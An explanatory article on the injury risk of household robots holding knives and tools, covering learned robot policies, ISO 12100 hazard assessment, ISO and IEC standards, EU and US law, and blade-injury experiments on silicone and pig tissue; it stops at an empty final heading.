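# Household robots with knives and other tools: assessing and limiting the risk of injury

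## Household robots that learn to use tools

A general-purpose household robot is meant to do many chores in an ordinary home, such as clearing a table, folding laundry or preparing food. Most designs have one or two arms ending in hands or grippers, and many of the newest are humanoids that walk on two legs. Engineers used to program a robot for each task. Now developers mostly train robots instead. People demonstrate a task many times, and a learning algorithm works out which movements go with which camera images. The result is a *policy*, a learned program that turns camera images, sensor readings and an instruction into robot movements.

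Some chores need a knife, a pair of scissors or a screwdriver, so someone has to decide whether the robot may hold one near people. A robot might be slicing a carrot with a chef's knife when a small child reaches for a slice. A video of neat carrot slices is good evidence of the robot's skill but hardly any evidence that it would stop for the child, because a robot that wouldn't stop could cut the same slices.

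### Training a policy from demonstrations

Most training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, often wearing a virtual-reality headset. To teach carrot slicing, an operator makes the robot pick up the knife, steady the carrot and cut, repeatedly, varying the carrots, chopping boards and lighting. Many times a second, the robot's computer records together the camera images, the joint positions, any touch readings and the movement the operator commanded. Someone adds a text label such as "slice the carrot".

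Training is then a prediction problem. The network receives the images, readings and label from one recorded moment and outputs a guess at the operator's next movements. The training program measures the gap between the guess and the record, adjusts the network slightly to shrink that gap, and goes on to another moment. In the simplest version it minimises the average of

‖π(o, ℓ) − a‖²

where o stands for the images and sensor readings, ℓ for the instruction, a for the movements the operator actually made, and π for the policy. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, trained its first Helix model with a standard regression loss of this general kind on about 500 hours of teleoperated recordings, according to the third-party notes in Alex Knowledge Base's *Helix*.

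The formula has no term for injury. A policy scores well by matching the operator, so any caution it has comes from caution in the recordings. If no operator ever put the knife down because a child came in, the policy has no example to copy. Small errors also tend to grow, because a robot that drifts a little from the demonstrated motion ends up in a position that no operator recorded, where its next guess is likely to be worse. Recording more varied demonstrations, including recoveries from mistakes, helps, but developers cannot record every kitchen.

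A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a large model trained on images and text. That training links the word "carrot" to what a carrot looks like, so the robot can often follow an instruction about an object that no operator ever handled. Teleoperation is slow and expensive, so developers are looking for substitutes. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes robots that learned to navigate cluttered rooms purely from first-person video of people. The company's Helix 2.5 model of September 2026 relies much more heavily on human data. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Figure started this model from random values, pretrained it on a large dataset of human behaviour named Index, and then adapted it to particular chores with task-specific data.

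### From camera image to movement

After training, the policy runs in a loop. The computer feeds camera images, joint readings and the instruction into the network, which outputs a short sequence of movements that roboticists call an action chunk. The motors carry out some or all of that chunk, and the cycle repeats with new images until the carrot is sliced.

The length of the chunk affects the risk to a child. If the robot carries out half a second of movement before it uses a new image, a child walking at one metre per second covers half a metre while the knife follows a movement that the policy chose for an empty kitchen.

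Many designs shorten this gap by splitting the work between a slow layer and a fast one. In Figure's *Helix*, the slow layer interprets the scene and the instruction, and the fast layer turns the result into movements 200 times a second. Alex Knowledge Base gives the slow layer's rate as seven to nine times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents a successor model with a third layer that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. This speed lets a robot correct a slipping grip almost at once, but the robot must learn to stop for a child from its training data or have a separate safety mechanism that stops it.

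An engineer specifies the path of a conventional industrial arm point by point, and the arm repeats that path on every cycle. A safety engineer can therefore work out in advance everywhere the arm and its tool will go and fence off that space. With a learned policy, an oddly shaped carrot or a change in the light can alter the path, so nobody can list every path beforehand. Engineers can still set outer limits on the motion and test a sample of situations, but they can learn little from reading the program. Figure says, for example, that the balance layer of its Helix 02 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code with a single network of ten million parameters.

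Factories can use physical barriers to separate robots from people. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that an earlier Figure humanoid positioned sheet-metal parts for about 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in South Carolina in 2025, and that BMW's account of the pilot mentions additional safety barriers and partitions. A family kitchen has no such barriers, and people come and go as they like.

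### What a held tool changes

A knife extends a robot's reach. With a 20-centimetre blade, the tip is about 30 centimetres from the robot's wrist, so turning the wrist at a slow 90 degrees a second moves the tip at nearly half a metre per second, even if the rest of the arm stays still. A distance limit that engineers calculated for the empty hand is too short by the length of the blade.

The edge also concentrates force. The robot in *A Perception-Manipulation Robotics System for Food Cutting* (2026) used a downward force setting of 30 newtons, about the weight of three kilograms. Spread over one square centimetre of padded fingertip, that force is a firm push, with a pressure of 0.3 megapascals. On a stretch of edge 20 millimetres long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide, the same force produces 150 megapascals, or 500 times the pressure. These dimensions are illustrative, but they show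 why a knife can make an otherwise harmless force dangerous.

The robot usually calculates the blade's position from its joint angles and an assumption about how the handle sits in its fingers. If the handle twists by ten degrees, the tip of a 20-centimetre blade ends up about 3.5 centimetres from its calculated position. The robot can also drop the knife, which may fall off the counter and land on someone's foot or within a child's reach.

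The protections built into a robot's body mostly don't extend to the tools it holds. NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, has a soft body and moves slowly, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026). Its hands have touch sensing and force control, according to *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026). Figure's fingertip sensors respond to forces as small as three grams. A soft body cushions a bump from an arm, but it can't cushion contact with a steel blade that extends beyond it. Fingertip sensors do detect some of the force on the blade, because the handle transmits it to the fingers. But cutting a carrot also produces force, and the amount the robot must allow for that task may be more than enough to cut skin.

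### Home robots in December 2026

Very few households have a general-purpose robot yet. 1X opened pre-orders for NEO in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, and says in *NEO Factory* (2026) that buyers booked 10,000 of them, a full year of production, in five days. In that statement, from April 2026, 1X promised first deliveries before the end of the year and gave its own staff priority for the robots then coming off the line, for development and testing in homes. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described NEO as an upcoming product in early November. Tesla has begun producing its Optimus humanoid in California and could start shipping it to customers in 2027, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026).

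Sales of humanoid robots are growing fast, but mostly outside homes. The market research firm Counterpoint Research estimated that more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to a summary in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth.

The best recent measurement of autonomous housework comes from Figure, which reported in September 2026 on tests of Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company had collected no training data in any of them. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, none of which involves a blade. They completed 237 of 420 blind-scored trials (56%), according to the Chinese news report *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (凤凰网, 2026). A comparison model without the pretraining on human behaviour completed 9%.

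Two other leading developers work mainly on the policies. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argues that the biggest challenge in robotics is generalisation, the ability to do even a simple task correctly in a new place, rather than dexterity. The company's robot closed cabinets, wiped up a spill and put dishes in the sink in a home that was not in the training data. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents the company's later general-purpose model as steerable and as having emergent capabilities. Google DeepMind's demonstrations of its Gemini Robotics model in March 2025 included folding an origami figure.

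There is less evidence on kitchen work with tools. Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute run of 61 actions, and in separate demonstrations it unscrewed a bottle cap and pushed exactly five millilitres from a syringe. Figure says all of this was autonomous. The food-cutting system is closer to the carrot example. Its developers trained one controller on cucumbers with a fruit knife and another on baguettes with a serrated knife, then compared them with fixed settings for chopping and sawing and with three human cutters. The fixed settings worked well when they suited the knife, but chopping straight down with the serrated knife failed on carrots, lemons and sweet potatoes. So a robot may not need much learning to slice a carrot if someone has picked the right knife and stroke. The comparison measured skill, in the form of cutting speed and slice quality.

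Videos need more care, because a teleoperated robot looks the same on screen as one running its own policy. Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels from Stanford University, became famous in early 2024 through footage of it cooking a whole meal under a person's control. The robot could do fewer tasks on its own policy, including sautéing a shrimp. Merritt notes that none of the chores NEO did for a Wall Street Journal reporter in 2025 was autonomous. 1X now says that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can schedule a remote expert for harder tasks.

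Robot makers often don't state whether the robot in a video is autonomous. Token Runner, a small site, checked ten videos from robot makers in October 2026 for *Who's Holding the Controller?* Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous. One had partial labels, five gave no indication, and the site could not check the last. The labels are also the makers' own claims, and a video of one successful take doesn't show how many failed takes came before it.

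### Hazard, risk and two different rates

A *hazard* is a possible source of harm. In the carrot example, the exposed blade is a hazard, and so is a knife lying close to the edge of the counter. Both are hazards even when the kitchen is empty. *Risk* combines the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood. When the child walks in, the blade is no sharper, but a cut becomes much more likely, so the risk rises. A blunter knife would reduce the severity, while a locked kitchen door would reduce the likelihood.

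Robot developers usually report a *success rate*, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task, safely or not. Anyone deciding whether to let a robot use knives also needs the *unsafe-event rate*, the share of all trials, including successful ones, in which a defined dangerous event occurs. Testers have to define the event before they start. If the robot is cutting a carrot near a child, the event might be "the blade moves within 30 centimetres of any part of the child".

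Suppose a robot is tested on slicing a carrot in 100 trials, and in each one a child-sized dummy rolls up to the counter. The robot slices the carrot in 90 trials, a success rate of 90%. The blade comes too close to the dummy in six trials, an unsafe-event rate of 6%, and five of those six still count as successes. More training might raise the success rate to 98% and leave the unsafe-event rate unchanged, or even increase it if the robot now continues in situations where it used to fumble and stop. A robot that put the knife down whenever the dummy appeared, and left it there, would score zero on both measures.

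Even a strictly scored success rate can leave out a lot about safety, as Figure's home trials show. The company gave no partial credit and failed any trial in which a human intervened for safety, 华尔街见闻 reports. This is a demanding test of skill, but the 183 failures combine trials in which somebody had to step in with trials in which the robot left a toy on the floor, and the 237 successes could include close calls that nobody interrupted.

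## Identifying the hazards and the standards that apply

Testers can count only the dangerous events that someone has defined beforehand, so a risk assessment starts with a list of what could go wrong. Engineers usually draw up this list by following ISO 12100, a 2010 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on risk assessment for all machinery. ISO's standards for particular machines, including robots, build on the same procedure.

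### The ISO 12100 procedure

The assessor begins by defining the machine's limits: its purpose, the people near it, the places where it will work and how long its parts will last. In the carrot example, the people might include the owner, a four-year-old and a grandfather with poor eyesight, and there may be a cat. The limits must also cover misuse that a sensible person could foresee, such as the owner asking the robot to hold the knife while she answers the door. Paul Yu, an engineer on ISO's working group for service robots, gives more examples in Intertek's *How Robotics Safety and Design Shape Human Trust* (2026), including children who suddenly run, curious hands and people distracted by their phones. Yu argues that a robot must stay safe even when someone interacts with it "incorrectly".

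Open-ended instructions make this step much harder. A food processor has one use and a few predictable misuses, but a household robot with a vision-language-action (VLA) model may try to act on almost any sentence, including "bring me the knife" from a four-year-old. Its maker has to either block most requests that involve a tool or assess a very long list of uses.

Next the assessor lists the hazards at each stage of use, including cleaning and breakdowns. A bare blade at the height of a child's face is a hazard however the arm got it there, so the list doesn't need to include the paths that a learned policy might take, which nobody could write down in full.

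For each hazard, the assessor then estimates the risk. In ISO 12100, the likelihood of harm depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the chance of a dangerous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. One simple way to combine these is to multiply them. Suppose someone is within reach of the blade on one carrying trip in ten, the robot makes a dangerous movement on one trip in 10,000, and the person fails to dodge half the time. The robot then cuts someone once in 200,000 trips. At that rate, 10,000 robots making four trips a day each would cut about 73 people a year.

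Those rates are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the three parts are independent, which they may well not be. Training recordings seldom show a person leaning over the counter, so the policy may be more likely to make a dangerous movement when someone is close.

If the risk is too high, the assessor reduces it in a fixed order of preference. Safer design comes first, such as buying pre-cut carrots, using an enclosed slicer or choosing a knife with a rounded tip. Protective measures come next, such as a guard around the board or a sensor that stops the arm when a hand approaches. Warnings and instructions come last. Design is preferred because a rounded tip still reduces the risk of stabbing if the software fails, while a sensor has to work at the right moment and a warning only helps people who can read it.

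The assessor then repeats the steps, because a fix can create a new hazard. For example, a sheath covers the blade while the robot carries the knife across the kitchen, but removing the sheath at the counter is an extra step during which the robot could drop the knife.

### The hazards of slicing one carrot

The table applies the procedure to a two-legged robot with a 20-centimetre chef's knife in a family kitchen. The ratings are rough judgements of the risk before any protective measure. A real assessment would use injury data and test results.

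| Situation | What could go wrong | Severity | Likelihood | Safer design to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching the knife | The robot drags other knives out of the drawer | Moderate | Low | One knife in a fixed holder |
| Carrying it | The tip meets someone coming round a corner | High | Medium | A holder beside the board, so no carrying |
| Cutting | Someone reaches onto the board | High | Low if the robot works alone, high if people share the board | An enclosed slicer |
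| Handing it over | The person takes hold while the blade is moving | Moderate | High | No handovers: the robot puts the knife down |
| Washing it | Someone reaches into soapy water and finds the blade | Moderate | Medium | A rack, so that no knife soaks in the sink |
| Storing it | A child finds the knife at the edge of the counter | High | Medium | A holder out of children's reach |
| Dropped knife | It lands on a foot or beside a child | Moderate to high | Medium | A handle that locks into the gripper |
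| Fall while holding it | The robot lands on someone, blade first | Very high, possibly fatal | Low | A fixed or wheeled base |
| Child or pet nearby | Every situation above becomes more dangerous | Up to fatal | Depends on the household | A short blade with a rounded tip |

A child or pet can be nearby in any of the other rows. Each of the six tasks can go normally, end in a dropped knife or end in a fall, with or without a child or pet in the room, which already makes 36 cases to assess. One condition can also cause another, as when a cat runs between the robot's legs and makes it fall.

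Carrying a knife ranks high because a robot that holds the blade level with a kitchen counter, about 90 centimetres from the floor, moves it at the eye level of an average four-year-old. In doorways and at corners, the robot and the child may not detect each other in time.

A fall by the robot has the worst outcome. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) report that the average humanoid weighs 66 kilograms and stands 163 centimetres tall, and they warn that a failing robot could collapse onto a toddler, a pet or an elderly person and trap them. If such a robot topples like a rigid pole, a hand that started 90 centimetres above the floor lands at nearly 4 metres per second. That is about eight times as fast as the knife tip moves when the wrist turns slowly, and the hand may land with much of the robot's weight behind it.

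An emergency stop that only cuts the power could make a walking robot fall while holding a knife. ISO's committee draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

The risks of washing and storing knives are easy to underrate because someone can be injured an hour after the robot has finished. The definition of an unsafe event therefore has to include where the robot leaves the knife.

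The risk rating for cutting depends heavily on the limits that the assessor set at the start. The robot deliberately presses a sharp edge downwards, but it stands still, the blade stays within a few centimetres of a board in a known position, and a guard can enclose the whole area. If the owner and the robot chop vegetables on the same board, cutting ranks highest, along with carrying and falling. If nobody may touch the board while the robot holds the knife, and something enforces that rule, most of the remaining risk lies in getting the knife to the board and back.

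### Standards for robots in homes

The standard closest to a household robot with a knife is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers three types of robot, including "mobile servant" robots, and applies to the safety of people of any age or ability and, where appropriate, of pets and property. ISO warned that no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts existed when the standard came out. An engineer could use it to identify a collision as a hazard but had no agreed figure for how hard a collision could safely be, let alone one with a blade.

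A second edition is close to completion. ISO (2025) registered the final draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, for formal approval on 24 July 2025, and it was still in the approval phase in June 2026. A webinar page from the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard", but this is weak evidence that the new edition has been published. Anyone relying on the standard should check ISO's catalogue for the current edition. The 2014 text stays in force until the new one replaces it.

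An earlier public draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), shows how the committee reorganised the rules. Most of its hazard clauses follow the ISO 12100 order of safer design, then safeguards, then information for users, and many add verification and validation. No heading mentions held tools, and the closest clauses cover the robot's shape, its stability while it carries a load, and collisions. A knife is relevant to all three because it lengthens the arm, counts as something carried and can turn a bump into a cut, so the assessor has to combine these clauses. The draft's scope is also "limited primarily to human safety" and no longer mentions domestic animals.

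The draft also has no heading for learned control. Its clause on autonomous decisions and actions takes up about one page of more than 120. Much of the protection comes instead from functional safety, the discipline of making sure that a protective function works when somebody needs it. The assessor rates the severity of the harm, its probability and the possibility of avoiding it, and these ratings determine how reliable the function must be. ISO 13849, one of the standards the draft relies on, grades reliability from a to e. Grade d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

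Engineers can calculate a reliability figure for a brake or a sensor circuit from the failure rates of its parts and checks on the design process. This method doesn't work for a neural network that mistakes a child's sleeve for a tea towel, because no part has broken. A maker who wants to meet a reliability grade therefore has a strong reason to keep the function that stops the blade outside the learned policy, in simpler hardware or software.

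A separate committee at the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO's counterpart for electrical products, is drafting IEC 63682, which treats household robots as electrical appliances. VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) describes the draft as part of the IEC 60335 series on household appliances, covering foreseeable hazards to "all persons" from indoor robots, including battery-powered ones. The scope does not mention held tools or learned control. The German comment period ran from 15 May to 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026). A home humanoid could plausibly fall under both IEC 63682 and ISO 13482, and its maker would then have to reconcile the two.

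Industrial standards are more mature, but they don't cover household robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), or ISO 10218-1, excludes consumer products and any use where the public has access. It also treats the robot as an incomplete machine, without a tool or a task. Part 2 covers the finished application and, as The Robot Report notes, now incorporates the once separate document on collaborative robots, the source of the best-known contact limits. So even in a factory, an engineer has to assess the robot together with its tool, task and workplace. A household buyer can therefore learn very little about how safe an arm is with a knife from its compliance with ISO 10218-1.

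The ISO draft on balancing robots also applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it refers to standards such as ISO 13482 for other settings. The fall listed in the carrot table therefore comes under the general stability clauses of ISO 13482, as there is no dedicated household standard for robots that balance. ISO is also preparing common requirements for service and industrial robots, but the document, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2026), was still a working draft in April.

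IEC's *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2025) sets out test methods for wheeled robots up to 1.75 metres tall but expressly excludes safety.

A study group at the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, examined these gaps. More than 60 people worked on it for over a year, according to The Robot Report, and their conclusions appear in the study by Prather and Keller. Most current standards assume a robot that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still, and the group doubts that extending them will be enough for humanoids. It wants a shared classification of humanoids, measurable tests of stability, and guidance on how people and robots interact. It also proposes that the standards body ASTM lead on test methods, the IEEE on performance metrics and ISO on safety thresholds.

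The group insists most firmly that there be an accepted safety standard before humanoids work around the public or untrained people. 1X has promised to deliver its first NEOs by the end of 2026, which would be before such a standard is in place. Research offers only partial help. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key standards lag behind the technology, and that researchers write about standards less often than about physical safety.

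### The dispute over the ISO 13482 revision

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the new ISO 13482 in *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, an IEEE Spectrum interview of 19 May 2026. Lee argues that safety in a home depends on how people and robots affect each other. For example, a grandfather who sees the robot coming with a knife might step back into its path, and the robot then has to react to a situation it caused. Lee accepts that the standard and its guidance recognise hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but says they contain no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise from this interaction.

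The magazine's introduction to the interview goes further and says, too broadly, that the whole update sets no limits and proposes no testing methods. The 2024 ISO draft has verification and validation clauses for most hazards, a mandatory annex on how well safety functions must perform, and a worked example for testing braking distance. Enforcement is also a job for governments, since an ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

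Lee's narrower complaint is more convincing. The draft defines a "hazardous speed" as one that creates an unacceptable risk, without giving a number to test against. It defines an "allowed contact" as any contact the manufacturer permits. It also lists an older standard on how fast people approach machines, with a footnote that users should consider whether such data suit elderly people and children. Two careful manufacturers could follow these provisions and still choose different distances between a moving blade and a four-year-old.

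IEEE Spectrum also asked why engineers can't simply restrict the conditions in which the robot operates. Lee answered that a robot that is safe only around healthy adults in standard rooms is hardly a domestic robot, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home. This is a good argument about the robot as a whole, but it is weaker for knives. The owner loses little if the robot refuses to pick up a knife while a child is in the kitchen, because it can still fold the laundry.

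Lee also asks who decides which behaviour counts as normal. Older adults are among the main intended users of care robots, but the working groups don't systematically include them. This affects the carrot table, because an assessor who assumes a quick-moving adult will overestimate a frail person's chance of dodging. Yu, a member of the ISO working group, had set out a similar aim three months earlier in the piece for Intertek. That piece mentions slow-moving elderly users but doesn't explain how a tester would measure safety around them.

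### What the law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It legally requires makers to follow the ISO 12100 order of preference, with design first and warnings last. If a maker follows a standard that the European Commission has officially listed, the machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements which that standard covers. The 2024 ISO draft includes an annex that matches its clauses to the regulation for this purpose.

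The regulation has specific rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If a system of this kind uses machine learning to perform a safety function, the maker must have it assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated. In the carrot example, a learned detector that stops the blade when it detects a child performs a safety function, so it needs this assessment. The policy that slices the carrot needs one only if the maker also relies on it to protect people.

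It isn't clear how many home robots these rules will cover. The phrase "self-evolving" fits a detector that keeps learning in the home better than one whose network the maker freezes before sale. The regulation also excludes household appliances that already fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules, and a robot with Wi-Fi that cooks and cleans might count as one. Those rules also require safety, but they generally let the maker assess its own product. So if a humanoid counts as an appliance, an outsider might never examine the software that stops the knife.

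The United States relies more on action after a product goes on sale. Workplace safety law doesn't protect a family at home, and the Consumer Product Safety Act doesn't generally require a robot to be approved before sale. Makers can have a robot certified to UL 3300, a North American standard, but federal law doesn't require this either. Until someone reports a problem, the maker may therefore be the only one to have assessed the risks of the robot and its knife. If a company has information that reasonably suggests its robot has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, it must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. The commission can then seek a recall.

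## Measuring how badly a held blade can injure

The carrot table rates severity with words such as "moderate" and "high", which two assessors could easily apply to different injuries. Injury researchers use defined severity classes instead. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses five classes, based on ISO 12100. The kitchen examples here are illustrations.

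| Class | Meaning | Example with a kitchen knife |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No visible injury | A dent in the skin that fades |
| S1 | Minor and reversible, needs first aid | A shallow cut |
| S2 | Reversible, needs professional treatment | A cut tendon in a finger |
| S3 | Irreversible | A severed finger |
| S4 | Fatal | A stab wound to the chest |

Current standards treat any broken skin as an injury, even a paper cut, so the researchers concentrate on the boundary between S0 and S1. With a knife, the higher classes matter just as much, because the same movement that nicks a finger could kill someone if the tip hit their neck.

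### Why a blade injures at low force

A knife's edge puts the whole load on a thin strip of skin, as the 30-newton example from the food-cutting robot showed, and its tip puts the load on an even smaller area. Skin under a knife tip dents and stretches until it splits. The fat and muscle below resist much less than skin, so the blade, still pushed hard enough to split skin, suddenly moves deeper. A force just below the splitting point may leave only a dent, while a slightly higher one may cause a deep wound.

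Forensic scientists have measured the force needed for a knife to split skin, partly because courts want to know how hard an attacker must have pushed. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a German Aerospace Center (DLR) study by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, cites tests with different knives in which the mean force was 76.5 newtons for bare skin and 173.2 newtons through three layers of ordinary clothing. The lower figure is the relevant one in kitchens, where people mostly have bare hands and often bare forearms. It is roughly the weight of 7.8 kilograms, and an adult can push that hard with one hand. Because it is a mean, some stabs must have needed less force, so a robot limited to 76 newtons could still pierce skin.

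The robot safety rules of the time did not account for blades. According to Haddadin and colleagues, an early version of ISO 10218 let a robot work beside people if it met any one of three conditions: a speed of at most 0.25 metres per second, a power of at most 80 watts, or a static force of at most 150 newtons. Haddadin's team considered these limits too strict for blunt contact, and their crash tests support that view. But 150 newtons is nearly twice the mean force needed to push a knife through bare skin.

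### Stabbing silicone and pig tissue

The DLR group then ran what it believed were the first robot experiments with sharp tools on biological tissue. *Evaluation of Collision Detection and Reaction for a Human-Friendly Robot* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008) presented early results, and the group followed it with a conference paper, *Soft tissue injury in robotics* (2010), and a longer article. The experiments used the DLR Lightweight Robot III, a 14-kilogram arm with seven joints and a reach of 1.1 metres, designed to work in physical contact with people.

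For *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011) chose a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, a pair of scissors and a screwdriver. They left each tool as sharp as it was when they bought it. They glued each one into a rigid mounting because a knife in a robot's fingers might slip a little, which would reduce the force on the skin.

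In the first test, the arm moved the kitchen knife towards a target 80 millimetres inside a block of silicone. It moved at 0.25 metres per second, the speed that ISO 10218 recommended for robots working beside people. With no reaction strategy, the blade went in 35 millimetres and the contact force was 220 newtons.

The group then tested a straight stab and a slicing stroke on a pig's leg. *Are robots with knives around humans a good idea* (Beciri, 2010) reports that without collision detection, most contacts caused deep cuts or punctures that could have been lethal in a person. With detection on, the wounds were shallower, and in a few cases the tool did not penetrate.

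*Are You Still Doubting Collaborative Robot Safety?* (Bélanger-Barrette, 2015) gives a more favourable account, based on DLR's video. In it, stabs at 0.64 metres per second left shallow wounds or none once detection was on, and slicing strokes with a kitchen knife and a scalpel did not cut the tissue. The article appeared on the blog of Robotiq, a collaborative-robot company, and calls the pig's leg lamb, so Beciri's "few cases" is the safer summary. Neither account gives depths to compare with the 35 millimetres in silicone. Haddadin also let the robot strike at his own bare arm with detection on. This showed confidence in the system, but a single demonstration is little evidence of how often it would fail.

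The robot detects contact from the torque in its joints, so it needs no sensor on the skin or the knife. A mathematical model of the arm predicts the torque each joint should need for the current movement, and sensors in the joints measure the actual torque. An unexplained difference means that the arm has touched something, and the robot can then stop or back away.

### Why a robot can soften a stab but not a fast blow

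A hard blow from a robot to a person's head lasts about 4 to 10 milliseconds, which is too short for the motors to reverse. Haddadin and colleagues therefore conclude that no collision detection is quick enough to soften a fast, rigid impact. A stab into soft tissue lasts longer, because a blade takes 140 milliseconds to travel 35 millimetres at 0.25 metres per second, and 55 milliseconds even at 0.64 metres per second.

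If the arm takes 10 milliseconds to detect contact and stop, the tip moves at most 2.5 millimetres in that time at the lower speed and 6.4 millimetres at the higher speed. The skin on the back of the hand is about 2.3 millimetres thick, so a reaction this quick could turn a deep wound into a shallow one, but it can't guarantee unbroken skin. Skin dents before it splits, which gives the robot a little more time to stop, though less on a finger, where bone lies close to the surface.

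The silicone test also suggests that most of the energy in a slow stab comes from the motors continuing to push, which a controller can stop. If the force rose steadily to 220 newtons over 35 millimetres, the knife did about 3.9 joules of work. Even if all 14 kilograms of the arm had been travelling at 0.25 metres per second, its motion would have supplied only 0.44 joules. On this estimate, the motors supplied nearly nine-tenths of the energy. In a fast blow, most of the energy is already in the moving arm when it touches the person.

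Blunt blows at these speeds are rarely life-threatening. Haddadin and colleagues tested industrial robots, including one that weighed more than two tonnes, against a simplified dummy head that was free to move. At 2 metres per second, the injury scores stayed in the car industry's lowest band. But these scores are a poor guide to smaller injuries. The group's simulations suggested that a heavy robot could break most facial bones at between 0.5 and 1 metre per second. Low speed and soft padding have to protect against blows like these. A robot holding a knife must also react, because low speed didn't keep the blade out of the silicone.

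The DLR results apply better to carrying a knife than to using one. An arm that moves a knife through empty air should meet almost no outside force, so it can treat any contact as a collision. It can't do that while slicing a carrot, because the carrot also pushes against the blade.

### Impact tests on pig feet

The DLR stabs involved a robot that kept pushing. Kirschner and a group centred on the Technical University of Munich, which includes Haddadin, have since studied the brief first impact. They express their limits as energy, because a robot can calculate its own energy before it touches anyone, whereas an engineer has to measure contact forces again for each new set-up. The formula is

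E = ½mv²

where v is the speed of the tool and m is the arm's *effective mass*, the mass it presents at the point of contact. Effective mass depends on the arm's pose and its direction of motion. If an almost straight arm thrusts along its own length, much of its weight is behind the tool, while a sideways turn of the wrist moves little more than the hand.

The group used unsharpened aluminium tools in three shapes: a wedge with a 90-degree ridge, the rim of a sheet about 1.5 millimetres thick, and the pointed corner of a tetrahedron, which the researchers call an "edge". They tested the tools on pig feet, whose dew claws, the small toes at the back, have a structure similar to human fingers.

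Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, first tested *constrained contact*, in which the body part cannot move away. They dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kilograms, fitted with the three shapes, onto dew claws 351 times, at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. Most impacts left imprints or cuts. The sheet also damaged bone in some of the harder impacts, and the corner damaged muscle.

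They then tested their data on a robot arm holding a cross-head screwdriver. They chose a pose with an effective mass of only 1.5 kilograms and drove the tip at 0.1 metres per second into claws fixed against a wall. Sixteen hits on the bone produced eight imprints and no cuts. A circuit board at 0.2 metres per second left an imprint on all 13 hits but made no cuts. These results are encouraging for screwdrivers, although 16 hits are too few to rule out a cut rate of one in ten.

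In *unconstrained contact* the hand can recoil, so only part of the tool's energy goes into deforming tissue. If a tool with an effective mass of 3 kilograms hits a free hand and forearm of 2.6 kilograms, that part is at most 46%, by the mechanics of collisions. The rest keeps the tool and the arm moving. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this case with two pendulums. One carried a pig's foot or claw and enough weight to imitate a forearm or a whole arm. The other imitated a robot with an effective mass of 3 to 9 kilograms and struck the tissue head-on at 0.25 to 2 metres per second.

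Of 720 impacts, 333 cut the skin. Slower impacts caused far fewer injuries. With the forearm weight, the corner cut skin in 54% of all impacts, in 25% of those at up to 1 metre per second, and in none at up to 0.5 metres per second. With the heavier whole arm, which recoils less, the corner still cut skin in 17% of impacts at up to 0.5 metres per second, while the wedge and the sheet did not cut skin at those speeds. Nineteen impacts also damaged a tendon or bone, all of them near the tip of a claw.

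A robot that brushes past a hand usually strikes it at an angle, so in the 2026 study Kirschner and colleagues added 1,080 glancing impacts on the same kind of pendulums. They tested angles of 45 and 70 degrees, where 90 degrees is head-on, at speeds of 1 to 2 metres per second, and recorded 107 cuts, 50 abrasions and seven tendon injuries. Not counting imprints, 11% of the impacts at 45 degrees and 19% of those at 70 degrees caused an injury, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

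The abrasions show how little older injury data helps with robots. The DLR study cites about 100 joules as enough to scrape skin. In the 2026 tests, 50 impacts scraped skin, although no impact carried much more than 20 joules.

### From energy to speed

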